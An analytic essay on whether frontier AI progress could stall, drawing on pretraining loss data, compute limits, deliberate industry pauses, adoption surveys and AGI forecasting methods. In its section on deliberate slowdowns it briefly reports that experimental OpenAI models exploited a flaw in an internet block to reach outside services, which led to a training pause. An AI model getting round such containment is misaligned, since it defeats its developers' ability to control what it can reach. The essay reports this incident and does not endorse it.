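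In November 2024, the claim that progress was already stopping became popular. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. In post-training, developers then teach it to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools.

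Two years later OpenAI published figures that help to check this claim. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining alone. It uses log-perplexity, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's best models now score below 0.8. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability rose from 37% to 40% and then to at least 45%.

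The improvement was very uneven. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) shows two straight lines fitted to the record, with a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.91 to 0.8 would have taken five years at the earlier rate, but takes about eight and a half months at the later one.

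The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08, about as much as the first line falls over its whole length. OpenAI's pretraining must therefore have improved very little in the following years, at least on this measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the data the same way and concludes that progress from 2023 to 2025 came mostly from post-training.

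So people who said in 2024 that pretraining had stalled seem to have been largely right about OpenAI, but those who inferred that AI had stopped improving were wrong. The frontier rose about 16 points on the ECI between GPT-4 and o1, and nearly 8 more by GPT-5. The figures don't show why pretraining slowed. OpenAI may have hit a technical obstacle or found that it got more from using its compute elsewhere.

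Post-training has its own limits. Hobbs and colleagues note that the gains from training models to reason appear to generalise less well than the gains from pretraining. Developers could expand reasoning training very quickly at first because it used so little of their compute, but the OECD paper projected that this growth would slow by 2026, as reasoning took up most of the compute available for training.

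There is only weak evidence that pretraining recovered just as post-training was running short of room to improve. Only a few models have come out since February 2026. The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so a larger share of code in the training data could lower the score without an equal improvement on other kinds of text. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about the economics of AI training, doubts that the shape of the curve is real.

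Still, the episode suggests that a stall would require more than many people assumed in 2024. Pretraining slowed for about three years, and other improvements more than made up for it. Technical limits would stop frontier progress only if pretraining, post-training and the search for new methods all failed at once and kept failing for years. That could happen, but a slowdown seems considerably more likely. Even some prominent sceptics of fast change do not predict a stall. AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that economic and social effects will take decades, but it describes a world with AI far more advanced than today's and does not claim that progress will stop there.

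### How long can the inputs keep growing?

Developers have bought much of their progress by spending more on each generation of models. Hobbs and colleagues give growth rates for frontier training over roughly the last decade. The right-hand column extends each rate for another five years:

| Input | Growth in a year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | more than 4 times | more than 1,000 times |
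| Cost of that compute | 2.8 times | about 170 times |
| Electrical power | 2.3 times | about 64 times |

On this trend, a company that spends $1 billion on the compute for one model would spend about $170 billion on a model five years later. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That would pay for less than half of such a model. Growth at these rates has to end, and the dispute is about when it will.

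The OECD paper cites an estimate that training runs can keep growing at their current pace until 2030, when the largest could use 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. Electricity supply would probably start to limit that growth around then. Data centres are expected to account for a fifth of the growth in electricity demand up to 2030 in advanced economies, where demand had barely grown for decades, and power stations and grid connections take years to build. Memory could also be a limit, because AI chips need a specialised kind that only three large companies make, and new factories are slow to build.

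Money could run short before electricity does. Investors will pay for a training run 170 times as expensive only if they expect the resulting model to earn far more than today's models. Hobbs and colleagues point out that investment could weaken if scaling adds too little capability, or if customers don't value the capability it adds.

Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. In his essays on compute, he has argued that companies got some large gains with little compute by expanding reinforcement learning from a very small base, and that they can't do this again. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander puts a worldwide compute bottleneck at about 2028 and lists it among the reasons AGI could arrive later than he expects.

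ETV Bharat reports that METR's study of Anthropic found no convincing evidence of a serious bottleneck within twelve months in training compute, experimental compute, data or algorithms. The finding doesn't contradict Alexander, since the twelve months end in autumn 2027, and it is only partly in tension with Ord. It also concerns a single company, which might avoid a general shortage for a while by outbidding others for chips. METR added that its view had changed during the assessment and that it might have missed some bottlenecks.

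### What a compute slowdown would do

A worked example shows how much a shortage of compute might matter. Researchers often combine training compute and algorithmic efficiency into one quantity, effective compute. If a company uses 5 times as much compute as last year, and better methods make each unit 3 times as effective, its effective compute is 15 times as large. The efficiency gain in this example is close to the OECD paper's figure: the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, which is a factor of 2.8 a year.

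Now suppose that capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so that each multiplication by 15 adds the same amount. If *c* is the yearly growth factor of compute and *a* that of efficiency, then

pace = ln(*c* × *a*) / ln 15

where a pace of 1 is the present speed. Suppose compute growth drops from 5 times a year to 1.5 times, while efficiency keeps growing 3 times. The product is 4.5, and ln 4.5 / ln 15 is about 0.56, so progress runs at 56% of its former speed.

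That would be a large change. An index that had been gaining 15 points a year would gain about 8, which is close to the ECI's speed before April 2024. A time horizon that had doubled every four months would take a little over seven months to double. But the frontier would still be rising about as fast as it did in the year after GPT-4. Even if compute stopped growing, progress would continue at ln 3 / ln 15, or 41%, of its earlier pace.

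The weak point is the assumption that efficiency will keep tripling every year whatever happens to compute. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Some methods also work only in very large models, so developers who can't build larger models may never benefit from them. Hobbs and colleagues consider it an open question how much efficiency growth depends on compute.

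Its effect on the example is easy to work out. If efficiency growth depended entirely on compute growth, its logarithm would shrink in the same proportion as that of compute growth. The middle case below lets half of it depend on compute:

| Compute growth | Dependence of efficiency on compute growth | Efficiency growth | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | any | 3 times | 100% |
| 1.5 times | none | 3 times | 56% |
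| 1.5 times | half | 2 times | 40% |
| 1.5 times | full | 1.3 times | 25% |
| none | none | 3 times | 41% |
| none | full | none | 0% |

Only the last row shows a stall, and it requires two strong assumptions. Compute must stop growing, and efficiency must depend on compute growth so completely that researchers find no better methods without it. The second assumption is hard to believe in full, because a laboratory whose stock of chips has stopped growing can still run as many experiments this year as last. It may find less each time as the easy discoveries run out, though AI systems that do part of the research could offset this. A shortage of inputs is therefore much more likely to slow progress than to end it, but the slowdown could be severe.

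The logarithmic relationship between effective compute and capability is also an assumption. If each doubling of effective compute adds less capability than the last, progress will slow even without a shortage.

### Slowing down on purpose

In 2026, for the first time, leading AI companies delayed their own training and publicly asked for limits on the whole industry. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that companies must improve their models more slowly because safety work was falling behind. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* stresses that he was not asking for a moratorium. He proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and then an international effort that would include authoritarian governments. Sam Altman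 of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI expressed support.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models later that month, after experimental models exploited a flaw in an internet block to reach outside services. Training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced this only on 23 October, by which time it had tightened security and barred internet access.

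Anthropic's delay is longer. In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei revealed that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how far it behaves as its developers intend). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that no security incident prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if necessary. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller-scale research has continued and will make up some of the lost time. Dozens of engineers who worked on capabilities have moved to safety, security and related teams, and more than 100 other employees are following.

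Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or will see the new one. It also points out that Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, so the delay had not yet held back any products. It concedes one piece of evidence that the delay is real: Anthropic had already told investors about it in an October stock-market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

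Even if the delay is real, it has little effect on the frontier. At 15 ECI points a year, six weeks of progress amount to less than 2 points, and even that assumes Anthropic would have set the next record and all its other research had stopped. A single delay shifts the curve slightly later without changing how fast the frontier rises afterwards.

A mandatory wait after training every new model would reduce the speed of progress. Anthropic says it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. If a company produced a new generation every six months and a 75-day wait stopped all its capability research, each generation would take about eight and a half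 months, and progress would run at 71% of its former speed. The real loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

Amodei also proposes that regulators block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds until safety has improved to match. He has not said where the thresholds should be, but progress could stall if safety work never reached the required standard. He prefers such thresholds to caps on computing power, and the effective-compute example suggests one reason. A cap that froze training compute would leave efficiency gains untouched, so progress could continue at about 41% of its former pace.

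On the same day, OpenAI made a related proposal in an essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They called for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI suggests using perplexity, together with other tests, to set the limits, which could rise in stages as confidence in safety grows. Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

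These measures would hold the frontier still only if they covered every developer close to it. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are at most a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If all the American companies stopped today and Chinese developers kept their present pace, the frontier would stay flat for six to twelve months and then rise again, led by Chinese models.

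This is one of Amodei's reasons for calling a full stop "infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also expects great benefits from AI and believes that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the worry about China is a reason not to stop alone, and he asks Amodei to say whether he would want a pause that included everyone. Mowshowitz also thinks that the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests. He says the essay doesn't explain why Amodei believes that Anthropic can build AI safely, or how it would notice if it couldn't. Amodei seems right for now that a full stop is infeasible, since no agreement that binds both American and Chinese developers is in sight. But he has not really answered whether a joint pause would be desirable.

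President Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. Under a voluntary White House accord, they agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has given four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. Such assessments may uncover dangers, but they don't limit the speed of development. Pressure for binding rules is growing, and Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift. But in early December 2026, Anthropic's delay was still in effect, OpenAI had resumed training, and the waiting periods and thresholds that would apply to everyone were only proposals.

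### War, financial collapse and lost chips

TSMC, a company in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. A war or blockade there could cut off new supply for years, because new factories take years to build and depend on specialised machines from a few suppliers. Existing chips would keep working. If the world's stock stopped growing, the effective-compute formula would give a pace of 41%. If a fifth of the stock wore out each year without replacement, the pace would be ln(0.8 × 3) / ln 15, or 32%. Both figures again assume that efficiency gains continue, which would be less certain in wartime.

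Companies could soften the loss for a while by moving chips from serving customers to training new models. They would give up revenue, so a government would probably have to pay them. A wider war could also destroy data centres, which would shrink the stock of compute much faster. Model weights would be easier to protect than the buildings, because a company can keep copies on several continents.

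A financial collapse is a more familiar danger, and it has happened to AI research twice. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a very critical report on the field for Britain's science funding body, and the government then stopped funding AI research at all but a few universities. The American defence research agency, now called DARPA, also cut its grants in the mid-1970s. Money returned in the 1980s, largely for expert systems, which were programs that applied rules written by human specialists. These were expensive to maintain. The market for the specialised computers that many of them ran on collapsed in 1987, and funding fell again.

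Researchers call these periods "AI winters". No index of capability existed then, so nobody can say exactly how far progress slowed. The field clearly lost companies, jobs and specialised machines, and many expert systems went out of use. But useful work continued, and in 1989, two years after the market collapsed, LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten postcodes, an early success for the methods behind today's systems.

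The comparison is reassuring about the direction of AI progress, but less so about its speed. In the 1980s a small team with one computer could do leading work, so the field could keep going on very little money. A frontier model now needs a huge data centre, and a loss of funding would hit the largest training runs first. In CFG's plateau scenario, a lack of investment prevents larger training runs by late 2026, and developers instead make existing models smaller and cheaper to run. Unlike most of their predecessors, today's AI companies have large revenues from customers. A stock-market crash that left those revenues intact would probably slow progress at the frontier. A crash would hold capability flat for years only if it left no company or government willing to pay for a better model.

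## Would AI still matter if progress stopped?

Many people who doubt that AI will keep improving still expect it to change the world. They have several arguments for this, which rest on different premises, so a reader can reject some and accept others. All the arguments assume that progress stalls, whether for lack of chips, money, ideas or permission.

### Adoption is years behind capability

People use only a small part of what existing AI systems can do, so they could keep finding new uses for years after progress stopped. This argument assumes that many worthwhile uses remain and that existing models are good enough for them.

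Recent estimates of AI adoption run from about 20% to nearly 90%. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) explains that the surveys cover different populations and count different things. The lowest figure is in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), based on a representative survey of American firms. The highest comes from McKinsey, a consultancy whose respondents often work for very large organisations. Three other sources fall in between: a survey of workers in the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), payment data from the finance company Ramp, and a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026).

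| Source | Population | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | US firms | Any business function, two weeks to 3 May 2026 | 19.8% |
| Federal Reserve | US workers | Generative AI for work, November 2025 | 41% |
| Ramp, in Benaich | US firms in Ramp's data | Paying for an AI product, September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Active use, according to an executive | 69% |
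| McKinsey, in Benaich | Organisations in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function, mid-2026 | Nearly 90% |

These figures don't measure how heavily each firm uses AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which analyses the same Census survey from a few months earlier, found that 18% of firms used AI and that 57% of those used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the survey covers. So fewer than 8% of American firms used it in more than three. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. The median forecast in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first report from a panel of 339 experts, is that AI will assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, about four times the share at the time.

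Adoption is also growing unevenly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), which reports McKinsey's survey, found that 40% of respondents at organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Across the OECD, 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, according to WAM's *AI adoption accelerates across OECD; major gaps persist among businesses and generations* (2026). The OECD expects more than 80% of large firms to use AI by 2030, but only about 45% of firms overall, as reported in Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026).

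On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates the lag between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that it lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. He estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to reach most jobs after becoming invaluable for them.

His estimates don't apply easily to a stall, because he assumes AI more capable than today's. He expects a short lag mainly because such a system could organise its own adoption, doing the work of the IT department that a firm would otherwise have to hire. If progress stopped before that point, the adoption of the personal computer would probably be a better guide to the lag.

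Low adoption may also mean that AI isn't yet useful enough. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, takes this possibility seriously in *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the text of a keynote he gave in July. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, and a firm could safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on every task, which would make it nearly useless for unsupervised work. Narayanan says none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguishes the two cases.

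During a stall, companies could still make some of these failures tolerable by building checks around existing models, but fixing others would require a better model. Nobody knows how much of the unmet demand is held back by each kind of failure, so the adoption figures are good evidence that change would continue but much weaker evidence that it would be large.

### Present uses and dangers

Part of the case that AI would still matter doesn't depend on adoption, because existing systems already do valuable work. Hobbs and colleagues cite a 2025 test of precisely specified digital tasks from 44 occupations, in which expert graders rated the AI's output as equal to or better than a person's 47.6% of the time. In mathematics, AI has solved some of the open problems left by Paul Erdős. Correct proofs would remain valid if progress stopped, and mathematicians could keep running the same models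 on other problems, although they would eventually run out of problems the models can solve.

Experts expect losses from cyber-enabled crime to more than double by 2031 even if AI progresses slowly and remains only a capable assistant. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The slow scenario still includes some progress, however, and much of this crime would happen without AI.

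A government can restrict a dangerous model as long as the developer controls access to it. In June 2026, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Such an order would not affect open-weight copies already online, so any harm those models enable would remain possible even if progress stopped.

That argument holds only if the released models can do serious harm. It also leaves out how much a stall would help defenders. If attackers' tools stopped improving, software companies could use the same models to find and repair their own weaknesses, and each repair would last longer, so the danger should slowly shrink. Some of the institute's forecasters were less hopeful, because old computer systems are hard to replace and people remain easy to deceive. Both points seem right, and they suggest that fraud would outlast attacks on well-maintained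 software.

### Technologies that outlived a crash

Railways, electricity and the internet all survived a collapse in the investments that had paid for them. British railway shares lost more than half their value after the mania of the 1840s, but the network kept growing for decades. A huge American electricity business failed in 1932, but most of the country's farms got electric power over the next twenty years. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by more than three-quarters between 2000 and 2002, while the number of internet users kept rising. Investors can lose money on a technology that still proves very useful, especially when the equipment they paid for can be bought cheaply afterwards.

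The comparison has three weaknesses. People remember these technologies because they succeeded, so the list leaves out inventions that failed. More importantly, locomotives, generators and computers all kept improving after the crashes. Their history is evidence that AI could survive a financial collapse, but it doesn't show what would happen if AI's capabilities stopped improving. AI chips also become obsolete much faster than railway lines, so cheap used equipment would be worth less after a crash.

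Factory electrification is the closest precedent for AI continuing to matter after progress stopped. Narayanan recounts that owners first replaced their central steam engine with an electric one and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, after owners had learned to put power wherever they needed it and had rearranged the building around the assembly line. They also had to change how they trained and hired workers. Much of the benefit therefore came from reorganisation, which could have continued even if electric motors had stopped improving.

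### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their general view of AI on this kind of history. They call it "AI as normal technology", and they count even electricity and the internet as normal. In their original essay, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they describe present AI, make a prediction about the foreseeable future and recommend treating AI as a tool that people can keep under control.

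In this view, the path from invention to economic effect has four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users learn to work with them, and finally whole organisations, professions and laws adapt. Narayanan thinks the last stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software engineering, where coding agents spread early.

He also uses software to explain why fast progress in one task may change a job slowly. Writing and debugging code is perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, and then testing, integrating and taking responsibility for the result. If AI makes the coding *s* times faster and leaves everything else alone, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

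1 / (2/3 + 1/(3*s*))

If coding takes a third of the time spent on a project, making it ten times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of 1.43, and even instant coding gives only 1.5. A better coding model would therefore add little, while a firm that sped up its decisions and testing could gain more with the model it already had.

In a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main obstacles lie outside the models, so AI will affect the world slowly even if models advance rapidly. For the same reason, they don't count a disappointing release as evidence for their view. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself with little human help.

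theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, replies that the dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, but better. If it will, it can also take over the deciding, the testing and the management of other AI systems, and the two-thirds in the formula no longer stay fixed. That is a strong objection to the view as a forecast for a world of continued progress. It has much less force in a stall, because present systems are well short of the full human range. Someone who rejects the normal-technology view in general could reasonably accept it for a world in which progress had stopped.

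### How important do experts expect AI to be?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the expert panel, has asked its members to rate AI's importance by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale. Nate Silver, an American statistician, devised this scale to rank technologies by their broad effect on society. Its upper levels, and the average probabilities from April and May 2026, are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The bottom row is what remains after subtraction, and the car and the printing press are examples from SuperDataScience's *Odds of AGI by 2040?*

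| Level | Meaning | Examples | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the printing press | 24% | 23% |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, the car | 35% | 34% |
| 7 or lower | Technology of the decade at most | Credit cards (level 7) | About 30% | About 35% |

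Experts gave a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity. Among those who had also answered nine months earlier, the mean rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' mean rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89. Most participants (74%) stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The levels depend on judgments about examples, so a difference of 0.2 indicates only a modest increase.

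The survey didn't ask experts to assume a stall, so its results don't establish that AI will matter regardless of progress. Suppose an expert thinks a stall has a 10% chance and gives AI a 70% chance of reaching level 8 or higher overall. Her probability without a stall must then be about 67% if she thinks AI would certainly reach that level during one, or about 78% if she thinks it certainly wouldn't. Both views are reasonable and produce the same survey answer, so telling them apart would require a separate question conditional on a stall.

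### How large would the effects be?

Economists who study present systems tend to expect modest effects. Daron Acemoglu of MIT published an influential estimate in 2024, based on a simple product:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

He judged that firms could profitably use AI for about 4.6% of tasks within ten years, and that it would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a gain of roughly 0.7% over the decade. His evidence on savings came from systems much weaker than today's, and the calculation leaves out new products and scientific discoveries. But doubling both estimates would still give only about 2.6%.

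Nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. That productivity gain is nearly half a percentage point a year, close to a forecast by the economist Tyler Cowen. He thinks human bottlenecks will limit AI to raising economic growth from about 2% a year to 2.5%, according to a summary of his talk in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026).

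An extra half a percentage point of growth a year would make the economy about 5% larger than it would otherwise be after ten years, and 16% larger after thirty. That would be a major achievement for any single technology, though few people would notice it from one year to the next. Neither Cowen nor the executives assumed a stall, so their forecasts are probably too high for this case. Acemoglu's may be too low, because AI is already more capable than it was when he studied it. A reasonable range for the total gain over a stalled decade is therefore 1% to 5%. Most of the uncertainty is about how many tasks present systems can do reliably.

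### A claim that is too weak to be wrong

The claim that AI will matter gives very little guidance, because it is true whether AI turns out like credit cards or like agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this problem in their own thesis, calling its core "a very weak claim" and saying that many readers find it almost tautological. They state it anyway because it conflicts with the expectation that superintelligent AI will overcome every obstacle to its own use. They also make some riskier predictions, such as that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events.

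The claim that AI would still matter after a stall also needs predictions that could prove wrong. It could predict that, five years after frontier AI stopped improving, at least 40% of American firms would report using AI in the Census survey and AI would assist with at least 15% of work hours. These thresholds are a little below the projections for 2030, which did not assume a stall. Another prediction could be that most executives would no longer report zero effect on productivity. If adoption stayed near 20% and output hardly changed, believers in the diffusion argument should admit that they were wrong.

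Even the stronger version leaves open how AI would matter. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan compares AI's potential to electricity's but expects the change to take decades. His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, replies that something on that scale still seems rather abnormal. They may disagree mainly about whether to call such a change normal. Whether AI would be like electricity or would replace human labour is more important, because electricity made workers more productive while nearly all jobs still needed people.

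Narayanan points out that AI translation was close to human quality nearly a decade ago, but the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. One reason is that people want much more translation when it is cheaper. This is evidence that a capable AI system can transform a task without ending the occupation, but we can't infer from it what would happen if AI could also do every other job a translator might move into.

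Belshaw's *The world is rarely as neat as any scenario* quotes two scenarios with the same contrast. In one, capital's share of income rises dramatically while labour's falls. In the other, AI augments many workers, displaces some and takes decades to spread. A government preparing for the first would think about who owns the AI systems and how people without wages would live. In the second, retraining and help for small firms would do more good.

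Individuals face a similar choice. Narayanan argues that people who expect AI to replace them may try to build wealth quickly before their skills lose value, while people who expect it to amplify their abilities should invest in skills that complement it. Someone who wrongly expects to be replaced will miss years of valuable learning. If AI does replace them, though, people who kept learning could have spent those years on skills that nobody will pay for.

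Each future in the table lasts about five years. AI could also replace human labour after a longer period of steady progress, so the last row concerns only whether to treat this as an immediate problem.

| Practical conclusion | Stall | Steady progress | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen defences against misuse of existing models | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Teach people to use AI and check its work | Holds | Holds | Holds, but lessons date quickly |
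| Retest important tasks with each new generation of models | Fails | Holds | Holds, more often |
| Build long-lived systems around one model's particular weaknesses | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Plan several years ahead by extending the recent trend | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Prepare now for widespread replacement of human labour | Fails | Fails | May hold |

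## How do forecasters separate whether a milestone is reached from when?

A forecast of an AI milestone can fail because the milestone never comes, or because it comes on a different date. Forecasters can keep the two doubts apart by giving each its own number:

P(reached by year *t*) = *p* × *F*(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance that AI ever reaches the milestone, or reaches it before a cut-off such as 2100. *F*(*t*) is the chance that AI reaches it by year *t*, assuming it does reach it. *F* rises from 0 to 1, so the overall chance of reaching the milestone by year *t*, *p* × *F*(*t*), never exceeds *p*. A forecaster who thinks progress may stall permanently should lower *p*. Expecting progress to be slow, but not to stall, is a reason to shift *F* later instead.

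In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo writes that a detailed model of dates is only appropriate for someone who has already asked simpler questions, such as whether AGI is possible and whether serious experts take it seriously.

### Why a median date is not enough

The public usually hears a forecast as a single median date, the year by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. Suppose Anna and Ben both say 2050 for AGI. Anna is certain AGI will come and sees a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050. Ben thinks there is only a 60% chance it will ever come. For his overall chance to reach 50% by 2050, his *F*(2050), the chance that AGI arrives by then if it ever does, must be 0.5/0.6, or 83%.

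Ben is less confident than Anna that AGI will ever arrive, but he expects it sooner if it does. If 2050 passes without AGI, Anna will still be certain that it will arrive. Ben's probability that it ever will, however, will have fallen from 60% to 20%, because he had put most of that 60% on it arriving by then.

A forecaster who gives AGI a 45% chance of ever arriving has no median arrival date, even if she thinks it will probably arrive within ten years if it arrives at all. An analyst who wants a date from every forecaster must either leave her out or invent a very late date for her.

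### An 80% chance before 2100

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about both parts separately. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that such a system exists. The experts also gave dates on the assumption that this happens, and multiplying those answers by 0.8 gives the overall chances:

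| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

Experts therefore give AGI less than an even chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when *F* reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the answers for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them puts the overall median at about 2057. Superforecasters also put the chance of AGI at 80%, with a median of 2047 if it happens, so their overall chance by 2047 is about 40%.

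The same numbers imply how the experts should change their minds if nothing happens. The chance that AGI still comes before the cut-off, once year *t* has passed without it, is

*p*(1 − *F*(*t*)) / (1 − *pF*(*t*))

The experts put a 40% chance on AGI arriving by 2050, 40% on it arriving between 2051 and 2100, and 20% on no AGI this century. If 2050 passes without AGI, only the last two possibilities remain, so the chance of AGI this century falls from 80% to 0.4/0.6, or about 67%. The median arrival date, assuming AGI does come before 2100, also moves from 2050 to 2065. If 2065 passed without AGI too, the chance would fall to 50%.

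These combined figures are approximate, because the median expert on *p* may not be the median expert on dates. Suppose three experts put *p* at 90%, 80% and 30%, and put the chance that AGI arrives by 2050, if it ever does, at 20%, 50% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own combined chances are 18%, 40% and 27%, with a median of 27%. The problem disappears if the people most confident that AGI will come also expect it soonest. That seems the more natural pattern, so the combined figures are probably not far off, but the institute would need to multiply each person's answers to be sure.

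The 80% is also a forecast of what panellists will agree on. They might take years to recognise AGI, or declare it too early. The other 20% therefore includes AGI arriving after 2100, never arriving, or arriving while the panel remains divided. It also includes cases where wars, crashes or deliberate pauses prevent AGI by 2100, since the published question doesn't exclude them.

A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, pointed out a more serious problem with an older question. The institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each of several scenarios in December 2030. A forecaster who expects 30% of them to choose the slow scenario should answer 30%, however likely she thinks that scenario is, so her answer isn't a probability of slow progress. For the 2026 question, forecasters instead give the probability that more than half of the panel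 will agree, which avoids this problem.

### Curves that always reach 100%

AI Impacts doesn't ask separately for *p*, the probability that a milestone is ever reached, in its surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the method used in the 2023 survey. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fitted a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters, to each person's three points and then averaged the fitted curves. Like any ordinary distribution of dates, a gamma distribution must eventually reach 100%, so the method sets *p* to 1 for everyone.

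Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years. For the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, their median answers were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. Someone who gave these answers might think that full automation has a 10% chance of ever happening, or that it is nearly certain within 500 years. The answers fit both views, but a gamma curve can represent only views in which full automation eventually happens.

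The other half received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, including the year by which the milestone would be 90% likely. Someone who sees only a 60% chance that the milestone will ever be reached cannot truthfully name such a year. For full automation of labour, the median answer was 100 years, but the mean was about a million. A few people must have typed enormous numbers, and some may have meant "never".

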